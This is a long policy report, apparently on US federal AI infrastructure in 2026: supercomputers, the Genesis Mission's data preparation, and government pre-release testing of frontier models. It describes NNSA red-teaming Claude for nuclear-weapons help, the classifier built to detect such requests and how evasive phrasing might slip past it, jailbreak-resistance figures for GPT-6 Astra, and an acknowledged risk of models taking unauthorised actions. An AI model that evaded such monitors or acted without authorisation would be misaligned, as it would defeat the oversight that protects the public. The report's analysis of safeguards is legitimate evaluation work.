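Lux was due in early 2026, but in mid-2026 AMD still described it as under construction and expected research projects to start in October. On 16 November it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place, with about 221 quadrillion calculations a second in the ranking's test. This result shows that the machine works, but not how much research has begun on it. Discovery is due in 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*.

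The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux for the department, has published the terms of access. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, equal to about 400 nodes running all year. Each node has eight GPUs, the chips that perform most AI computation. Half the time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paid access, and AMD will use some of that half for its own development and testing and offer some to new partners. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, enough to run 40 nodes continuously.

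Researchers who use the department's computers for free are generally expected to publish their results, while paying customers can usually keep their data and results private. Oak Ridge staff administer Lux, so buying time on it doesn't let AMD see another customer's files. Lux's security controls allow data under ordinary export restrictions, but not yet health records or technical data covered by the arms-export rules, and they don't allow classified work at all.

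The public gets half of a fast machine that the department might otherwise have waited years to afford. Whether that is a good bargain depends on AMD's share of the cost, which the billion-dollar total doesn't show.

Argonne's machines are larger and their status is less certain. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, in 2026, followed by Solstice, with 100,000. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether Equinox has arrived. Oracle was to lend Argonne's scientists computing capacity in the meantime, which is useful for research but leaves them working on the company's hardware.

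### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented product of this cooperation is a filter designed to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons. It was difficult to build because NNSA, which knew what questions were dangerous, couldn't share all of that knowledge with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of its users' conversations.

NNSA began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. From April 2024, its experts deliberately tried to make the model give dangerous help, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and the findings remain secret.

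After a year of this, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. This was presumably possible because a description of a suspicious question can be much less secret than the correct answer. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a *classifier*, an AI system that assigns each conversation to a category, as a spam filter does with email.

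To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through it. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. Neither side had to share its secrets, because the prompts contained no real user's words and the labels revealed little about weapons.

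The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. With no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, and a miss rate of 5.2% produces an overall error rate of 3.8% only at about that proportion. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

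Zero false alarms in 81 attempts is a good result, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations. The test was also somewhat easy, because the harmful prompts came from the same expertise as the indicators, and someone trying to avoid detection would write differently.

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that only discussed the news. A second step, in which Anthropic's system summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the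 artificial test because the prompts were not written for the classifier, but they still came from professionals simulating misuse. Anthropic gave no detection or false-positive rate for real traffic.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets. This is a fair challenge while NNSA's findings stay secret, because outsiders can't tell whether Claude was ever dangerous. But a model could still help by finding and explaining public material that a beginner would struggle to put together. A record of who asks for such help is also useful, even when the answers are poor. The classifier's larger limitation is that it monitors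 only Claude, and a government with a secret weapons programme could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would need the agency's experts to update the indicators, and the 2026 dispute has put that cooperation in doubt.

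### Evidence of scientific benefit

The laboratories have measured large gains from computing, but the clearest ones did not come from frontier models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes a system that uses a physics simulation to forecast tsunamis from seabed sensor readings. It solves a problem with a billion unknowns in less than 0.2 seconds, which Livermore calls a 10-billion-fold speed-up over existing methods. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The speed-up apparently excludes a long calculation that the team ran once beforehand on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer. That is reasonable for an emergency warning, where only the final step has to be fast.

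Other teams at the laboratory use specialised AI. One program searches for new alloys, where the number of possible combinations grows quickly as elements are added. Ten candidate elements can form 1,023. Another project used El Capitan to predict the structures of more than 41 million proteins. AMD claims that researchers on Frontier, an older Oak Ridge machine that uses AMD chips, cut the analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, but its post cites no study and the company is promoting its own product.

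Most of the public evidence on frontier models is about how many people use them. Researchers who tracked Argo at Argonne for several months found a small but growing group of users. Nearly all Livermore employees have been using LivChat, an in-house AI tool, according to the laboratory's annual report (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Like the user numbers for GenAI.mil, these figures don't measure how much the tools help.

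A clinic at eight of the department's sites in July 2026 came closer to a real test. Participants used AI agents to look for bent, broken or missing struts in X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, and the organisers had the correct answers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026) reports that participants were enthusiastic but does not give the number of defects the agents found. One scientist there, Magi Yassa, had more than 1,000 electron-microscope images from a single project and thought AI could help sort them. She is probably right, because sorting images is tedious and an expert can check a sample fairly quickly.

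The models on Venado may have produced stronger results, because their users have problems and data that nobody else has. Los Alamos and NNSA said in 2025 that the models would accelerate national-security research, but any measurements since then are probably classified.

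## Preparing federal research data for AI

*AI-ready data* is data that people have documented, formatted and cleared well enough for a team to train or test a model on it without further repair. The scientists who took a set of measurements can usually interpret them easily, but a model has only the file, in which the column headings may be initials, the units may be missing, and a run of zeros may mean that someone had switched off the detector. Federal agencies hold an enormous amount of research data, and much of it isn't AI-ready. NASA alone has more than 150 petabytes from its missions (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), too much for scientists to examine every observation by traditional methods.

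The largest attempt to change this is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy (DOE) leads. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, told Congress in December 2025 that it would need a "very concerted effort to go discipline by discipline and field by field", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). He still spoke of "a huge amount of effort" in a November 2026 interview with Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

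### The platform and the American Science Cloud

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the work and has the President's science adviser coordinate the other agencies. It also directs the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing with AI agents, simulation and design software, scientific *foundation models* (large models that other teams can adapt to narrower tasks), secure access to datasets, and laboratories and factories that AI can partly direct.

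*AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) describes a planned loop in which one agent proposes a hypothesis, others set up a simulation or design an experiment, and an automated laboratory carries it out. The results would then go back into the platform as new data.

Researchers reach the data and computers through the American Science Cloud, which spans multiple sites. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a presentation from late March, lists 17 infrastructure partners, including the supercomputing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The cloud gives users common interfaces, a data catalogue and one system for access and computing time. A companion project, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, builds reusable software for models, and its Data Detectives group finds out what data exist and where. Congress funded some of the early work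 in its July 2025 budget law, which gave DOE $150 million to curate the laboratories' data for AI and begin building models with it.

### The deadlines

The order set seven deadlines. Only the list of challenges and the annual report had to go to the White House, and the order did not require DOE to publish any results, so outsiders can confirm only some of them.

| Due | Task | Known result |
|---|---|---|
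| 23 January 2026 | DOE lists at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February and may have sent them to the White House earlier |
| About 22 February | The science adviser reviews the list and coordinates a longer one | Officials announced 33 challenges on 22 July |
| 22 February | DOE identifies computers, storage and networks | The March presentation covers part of this |
| 24 March | DOE identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add outside data securely | On 27 March an expert group was still working on a security and vetting plan |
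| 22 July | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and factories | Unclear |
| 21 August | DOE seeks to demonstrate an initial operating capability on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video of the platform on 22 July |
| 24 November | DOE sends the President its first annual report | Unclear |

The August deadline matters most because the Energy Department was supposed to show by then that the platform works. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video that was shown after several delays and left some of the audience feeling let down. In the video, a user signs in once, chooses a frontier model, generates a key and starts work without waiting for a purchase. The platform was also supposed to offer simulation agents and datasets from the national laboratories.

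The department probably met the order's wording, which only requires the Secretary to "seek to demonstrate" a capability. In defence procurement, though, "initial operating capability" usually means that the first users can do real work with a system. A video doesn't meet that standard, and in July the outside teams were still waiting for access. Completed research by one of those teams, with a record of which parts the platform did, would be much better evidence.

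### Money and partners

DOE's grants are the most definite funding. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards, and in March 2026 it invited applications for another $293 million. On 22 July it chose 278 teams from 342 institutions and allocated $250 million of the $293 million. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test an idea, and larger teams were to get $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest award, for nuclear energy, is $60 million, which is four times the planned maximum and nearly a quarter of the money allocated that day. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), Gil later said the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and selected 297 projects, so about 6% of proposals succeeded.

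Most of the larger figures are for promised funding. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, though Congress had not yet passed the fiscal 2027 budget. NIST joined on 4 August with two efforts, in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) also mentions a $1 billion partnership between DOE and Japan.

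Companies had pledged $2.5 billion by November. In July, DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026) had put pledges to the mission's consortium at about $800 million. The contributions include computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units by which developers charge for use. A company can value these at list price even though they cost it much less, and they can't be used to pay a curator's salary. The partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

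The White House asked Congress to give DOE's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027, but both chambers refused. Wilkinson reports that the Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, and that stopgap funding at the 2026 level runs out on 11 December. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

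### Taking a dataset through the steps

Lawrence Livermore has published a dataset small enough to follow through the whole procedure. It contains 10,000 runs of JAG, a simplified simulator of inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. Each run has five input numbers, 15 output numbers and four X-ray images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images contain 16,384 pixel values per run and about 164 million in total, which take up roughly 655 megabytes at four bytes each. The files are arrays for NumPy, a widely used Python library.

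An inventory has to record that the dataset exists, where it is and who looks after it. Livermore has also used JAG to make a collection of about 100 million runs, so a catalogue entry that reads "JAG fusion data" is not specific enough. When an inventory is poor, teams spend weeks looking for files or pay to repeat work that another laboratory has already done. *From Data Gravity to Discovery* (Berl, 2026) lists difficulty in finding data and getting permission to share it among the usual obstacles. Seth Berl, formerly DOE's deputy chief data officer, now runs a company that sells data preparation. He therefore has an interest in the problem looking large, but DOE's decision to hire "detectives" supports his account.

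*Ownership and consent.* This step is short for the JAG runs, because Livermore produced them itself and they describe no people. It is much harder for measurements that a university or company made at a DOE facility, because the old agreement may cover only one project and not mention AI. Grisham lists data-use agreements, including those between DOE's own sites, among the mission's major challenges. Medical data also raises the question of consent, because patients who agreed to a cancer study didn't necessarily agree to help train a commercial model. Mistakes usually come to light only after training, when an owner or patient objects and nobody can cleanly remove one record's influence from the weights.

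*Classification and export control.* A reviewer checks whether the data reveals nuclear-weapons information or technology that the law keeps from foreigners. Fusion pellets and thermonuclear weapons share some physics, so JAG needed a substantive check. JAG leaves out most of the complicated early part of an implosion, which presumably made it easier to release than the output of Livermore's full simulation codes. Reviewers who are too strict can keep a harmless dataset from being released for decades.

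The hardest case is the *mosaic effect*, in which datasets that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined, as the Pentagon's supply and deployment records might. Reviewing files one at a time can't catch this, and the failure may go unnoticed until an adversary uses the secret. Experts with security clearances could look for it by questioning a model that has access to the whole collection before anyone else gets access.

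*Cleaning and metadata.* Curators remove failed runs, make units consistent and mark missing values, but they can also damage the data. If a curator deleted the JAG runs with unusually high energy output as errors, a model trained on the rest would have no examples of the implosions that fusion researchers most want to understand. The mistake would show up as accurate predictions for ordinary runs and poor ones for the best runs.

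Genesis plans three levels of *metadata*, or information about the data. A short structured record lets software find the dataset. A *data card* describes the dataset's background, file layout and terms of use for people and machines. For the most valuable published datasets, specialists also write a *datasheet* on how they made the data and where it is unreliable. Grisham wants people to write the datasheets because much of the knowledge is in their heads, though AI may produce a first draft.

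The most useful fact a datasheet for JAG could give is that a simplified simulator produced every number. A model trained on the runs learns how JAG behaves and may be wrong about a real pellet. Ana Kupresanin, who co-leads the Genesis data team, says in Berkeley Lab's *Connecting Data, Computing, and AI for Scientific Discovery* that scientific data comes with its own assumptions, limitations and uncertainties.

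*Provenance* is the record of who collected the data, when and how, and of every change since. For JAG it should include the simulator version, the range of each input and any rescaling of the outputs. Without the scaling factors, nobody can convert a model's prediction back into physical units. Poor provenance often goes unnoticed until somebody finds a calibration error and can't tell which models were trained on the faulty files. A digital fingerprint of each file shows tampering only if it happened after the fingerprint was made.

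The Genesis loop makes provenance more important. Its designers expect to store the agents' reasoning and results beside the original data so that later models can learn from them. Every item needs a label showing whether an instrument, a simulator or an agent produced it, or a later model could learn from an earlier model's mistake as if it were a measurement.

*Access level.* DOE's planned system has green, yellow and red security zones, presumably in rising order of sensitivity. Each laboratory keeps control of its own data and agrees to common requirements through a "data contract". Berl distinguishes open science, where the default is to share, from weapons data, which only cleared people may see and which needs full-time cleared staff to manage it. JAG is public. Agents create a new difficulty for restricted data, because an agent with a scientist's login can open more files in an hour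 than the scientist would in a career. The obvious warning sign is a sudden increase in bulk reading in the access logs.

*Training and testing.* A team has to set some data aside for testing before it trains a model. Holding back 1,000 JAG runs at random tests how well the model fills gaps between its training examples. Holding back the runs in the top tenth of one input's range, also about 1,000 if the inputs are evenly spread, tests how well it predicts outside the range it was trained on, which is much harder. If the training data contains near-copies of test runs, the model will score very well on the test but much worse on new data. A frontier model may also have been trained on any public dataset, which is one reason evaluators keep some test questions secret.

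A model can memorise parts of its training data, so restricting access to the data does little if anyone can download the model's weights. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled human genetic data, because the models might leak it. A model trained only on JAG does not raise this problem. *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (DOE, 2026) announced open-weight models for science. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) names the first as Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with the company Arcee. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so every dataset used to train it has to be fit for publication.

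People at large facilities do these steps continuously. Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, is building a platform to store datasets from Genesis projects and supply them to models, because raw detector output often lacks the structure and metadata that models need.

### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, best shows why preparing research data is worth the effort. It opened in 1971 with seven structures at Brookhaven, now a DOE laboratory. Determining a structure could take years in the laboratory. Journals eventually required authors to deposit their results, and the archive developed a common format and quality checks.

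In 2020 Google's DeepMind used about 170,000 of these structures to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 2 won that year's international prediction contest, and many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand for each one in the training set. Two DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

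The Protein Data Bank's American managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the training set would cost about $17 billion, which no AI company would have spent on a speculative project. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced $100 million for AI-ready datasets that will work similarly to the Protein Data Bank, FedScoop reports. That is about 0.6% of $17 billion. It could pay for a lot of curation, but very few new measurements compared with the number in the Protein Data Bank.

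Other fields may not be able to repeat AlphaFold's success. Protein structure prediction has an unusually clear question, a standard form of answer, and a contest in which researchers predict unpublished structures. AlphaFold also learned from huge public databases of protein sequences. Materials science and fusion have several kinds of data, many instruments and less agreement on what counts as a correct answer. Agencies can still copy the archive's depositors, who did the routine work well for 50 years without knowing that a model would need it.

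### Open, controlled or exclusive access

Open release lets anyone download and reuse the data. It costs little to run, and outsiders can find errors or uses that the owners missed, but a release can't be undone. Removing names from genetic records doesn't reliably protect people, because a genome identifies the person it came from and partly identifies their relatives.

With controlled access, an applicant states a purpose, signs an agreement and often works inside a secure system. In *federated learning*, which Berl recommends for DOE, the data stays at each site, so no central copy is made. A copy of the model trains there, and only its updated numbers leave, though these can still reveal something about the records. These controls also take up researchers' time, especially at small universities with no compliance staff.

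Exclusive access for one company or a few partners is the hardest to justify. A company might offer to scan and clean decades of paper records if competitors can't use the result for some years. The public benefits if the records would otherwise have stayed on paper, and Berl suggests that industry might pay for datasets. But taxpayers have already paid for the measurements, and the advantage of training on the data first can outlast the contract. Any such deal should be short, leave the original records available to others, and give the government the cleaned version.

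The Genesis order leaves much of this to DOE, which must write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments, and "maximize public benefit" in its partnerships. Teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk, much as in the laboratories' joint research agreements. Those terms settle who owns an invention, such as a new alloy, but not whether later teams can use the cleaned data or the trained model.

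The public does not necessarily lose when companies profit from public data. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for anyone to use, but it published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without the code at first and later limited the weights to non-commercial use. Because the Protein Data Bank was open, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was able to train a similar model, Boltz-1, within months and release it for commercial use too. Open data kept DeepMind's restrictions from creating a monopoly, a protection that an exclusive licence to the data would have removed.

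Open release looks like the right default for physics, materials and other data that isn't about people. Personal data needs controlled access, and so does data that poses a specific security risk. That risk has to be one a reviewer can describe, because otherwise offices could use security as an excuse to keep disorganised data closed.

### The National AI Research Resource

Even open data is of limited use to a university group that can't afford the computers to work with it. NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to help such groups. Researchers and teachers apply for computing time, models and datasets that agencies and companies have contributed. NIH and DOE lead the pilot's branch for work on sensitive data.

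A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress never provided money on that scale, and the pilot relied heavily on donations. In 2025 NSF invited bids for a centre to run the resource permanently. Like the American Science Cloud, the resource offers computers, models and data through a single entry point. The NSF programme serves American researchers and students in general, while Genesis grants go to teams working on 33 challenges the government has picked, so a researcher whose idea fits none of them probably has a better chance with NSF.

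The two also compete for money, at least indirectly. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Liu (2026) reports that the President requested $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion in 2026. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about launching them alongside a proposed 55% cut. His concern applies to data because NSF helps pay for the Protein Data Bank. Curators' salaries are easy to cut, since the damage takes years to appear.

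### Datasets that agencies have withdrawn

While DOE has been collecting data for models, other agencies have removed or stopped updating some of theirs. At the end of January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed health datasets and web pages to comply with an order on gender. A federal judge made the government restore many of them in February. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of weather disasters costing $1 billion or more, which went back to 1980. The non-profit Climate Central later revived it.

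The total loss is hard to count because Data.gov, the federal catalogue, mostly contains links. An entry can disappear when an agency only moves a file, and a deleted dataset can still be listed. Ten days after the January 2025 inauguration, the catalogue listed about 2,000 fewer datasets, out of roughly 308,000. Harvard's law library has copied more than 311,000 Data.gov datasets, about 16 terabytes, with digital signatures that let users check that nobody has altered the copies.

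The best-known withdrawals concern health, climate and social conditions, so they barely affect the physics and materials data that many Genesis teams need. They matter more for challenges such as predicting the water available for energy production, which is also on DOE's list and depends on long weather records. An outside archive can save existing data but can't take new measurements, and a model trained on a record that stopped in 2025 will gradually become worse at describing the present.

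## Getting access to a model before its release

No federal law requires a company to let the government test a frontier model before release, so the government has to ask. Since June 2026 it has had two official ways to do so. CAISI, the evaluation centre at NIST, has voluntary agreements with developers that cover several kinds of danger. Executive Order 14409 created a separate arrangement, centred on the NSA, that covers only cyber capability.

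Officials want access to a model before its release because problems are easier to fix then. The developer can still retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets it. Withdrawing a model is harder once customers rely on it, and impossible once its weights are public.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Both companies agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated the first two to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

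Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing the revised documents as "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records what both sides intend without giving either a right to sue, so a developer could probably stop cooperating without a legal penalty.

NIST says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators need these versions because a refusal hides what the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with only the public version of Astra would learn a lot about its safeguards, but much less about what someone could do with stolen weights or a new way around the safeguards.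 Evaluators also need to test the public version, because results without safeguards overstate what an ordinary user can get from the model.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask classified questions about subjects such as weapons design. But testing there makes it harder to tell the developer what went wrong, since most of its engineers have no clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration faced the same difficulty with Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

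CAISI has few specialists in nuclear physics or pathogens, so it relies on experts from other agencies. They can join evaluations and regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

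By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that developers still had not released. NIST doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, and it mentions "voluntary product improvements" without giving examples. The count therefore shows that developers cooperate regularly, but not how often a test has led a developer to change a model.

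Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with agreements, although CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists both as signatories of the September White House accord. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### Why the executive order came

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would first give Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that these partners were to strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available. Frontier models had become good at finding flaws in important software that people had overlooked for years. Early access to the model is valuable because whoever finds such a flaw first can repair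 or exploit it. Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who got that access.

By early May, news reports said the administration was considering an order on cybersecurity and even government clearance of new models. The administration debated the matter for months, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. A May draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model, according to Your AI Reference (2026), but the exact figure is uncertain because that source is a small website.

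There is better evidence for the postponement. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness. He said at the time that he cancelled the first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days. It doesn't name Mythos, but its timing and focus on cyber capability make the connection fairly clear.

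### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals with access to models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a test and design a voluntary framework. They had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST. NIST, which houses the government's most experienced evaluators of commercial models, therefore had an advisory role in the design.

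Clause (a) requires the agencies to maintain a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. NIST isn't on the list of those to be consulted. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

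The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to make a pathogen. Early testing for that danger would depend on CAISI's agreements. In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

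Under clause (b), the framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order doesn't define "access", so it could mean anything from an ordinary login to a copy of the weights. The developer and the government can also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

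The order places the 30 days of early access before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Many press accounts instead place the period before public release. Breaking Defense, for instance, described 30 days of early access for agencies and trusted partners "prior to publication".

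The difference can be large. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 September. On the common reading, it would begin on 2 October, after the banks had the model. Thirty days is also a maximum. The developer doesn't have to wait if the evaluators haven't finished, and they can't veto the release.

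The 30-day access period also depends on a planned release, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months, or let it run agents on the company's network, before the period applies. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with Astra's abilities could cause harm during development if it took unauthorised actions. A developer can ask about a model's status earlier, but the order sets no deadline for doing so.

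The choice of trusted partners has commercial as well as security consequences. A company with early access can repair its software while its competitors remain exposed. Morrison Foerster lists the chance to shape the network of partners among the advantages of taking part. Another part of the order encourages access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have valuable systems and few security staff. There are no public criteria for choosing partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so a hospital that gets no access can't tell whether it was ineligible or overlooked.

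Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only that section. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including export controls, so the government can still use those powers to restrict a model without contradicting the order.

The NSA doesn't need a developer's consent to assess a model that is on general sale, but it can't test an unreleased one unless the developer provides it. Breaking Defense was therefore only partly right to argue that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking because the order requires the agency to do it regardless.

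### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready. The administration met companies the next day to discuss it, but has published very little. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

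The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* summarises an official's rough description of the tests. Evaluators are to find out whether a model can identify vulnerabilities, break into outside networks or do other things that would help an attacker. The official did not say what counts as failure or what happens to a company that declines to take part. Seoul Shinmun's *오픈AI 차세대 모델 아스트라, 美 정부 ‘사전 위험 검증’ 첫 시험대* (2026) reported that it was still unsettled on what grounds a release could be restricted, how trade secrets would be protected and how much would be disclosed.

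Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even say that a review took place. An outsider who hears nothing about a new model can't tell whether it passed, the government found a problem, or the developer never submitted it.

The order has no separate provision for open-weight models, and it is unclear whether the unpublished framework does. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can volunteer it like any other model, and clause (c) covers "publication" and "distribution" as well as release. But staged release works poorly for these models. The developer could send the weights to a few partners first, but any of them might leak the file. After publication, the developer could not limit the most dangerous functions to approved users.

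The 30 days therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a warning after publication comes too late. After publication, the NSA can easily test the model by downloading the weights and running them on its own classified machines. That will usually be the only option for models from Chinese developers, who have little reason to send the NSA an early copy.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

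Astra was expected to be the first model to go through the new process. The public record gives these dates, all in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shows the model to officials in Washington |
| 1 August | Deadline for the framework |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the framework is ready |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capability and that government agencies will test the model |
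| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Axios publishes Altman's confirmation that the government has reviewed Astra, and OpenAI releases it |

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. The company reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reports that the company also told the administration it would delay the release. The delay therefore seems to have resulted from OpenAI's own tests.

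Altman called the government's review "productive" and noted that it was voluntary. "But we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review's start date and length are not public. If the government got access only after the 7 August announcement, it had at most 27 days before the release. A 30-day review beginning on 4 August, when officials met the companies, would have ended on 3 September. The dates fit the order's limit, but that may be a coincidence. Some officials had seen the model in July.

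It is also unclear who tested Astra and whether the NSA designated it as a covered model. OpenAI's own Critical rating doesn't show whether the NSA designated the model, because the NSA's threshold is secret. Altman spoke of engaging closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which suggests that CAISI had some part in the review.

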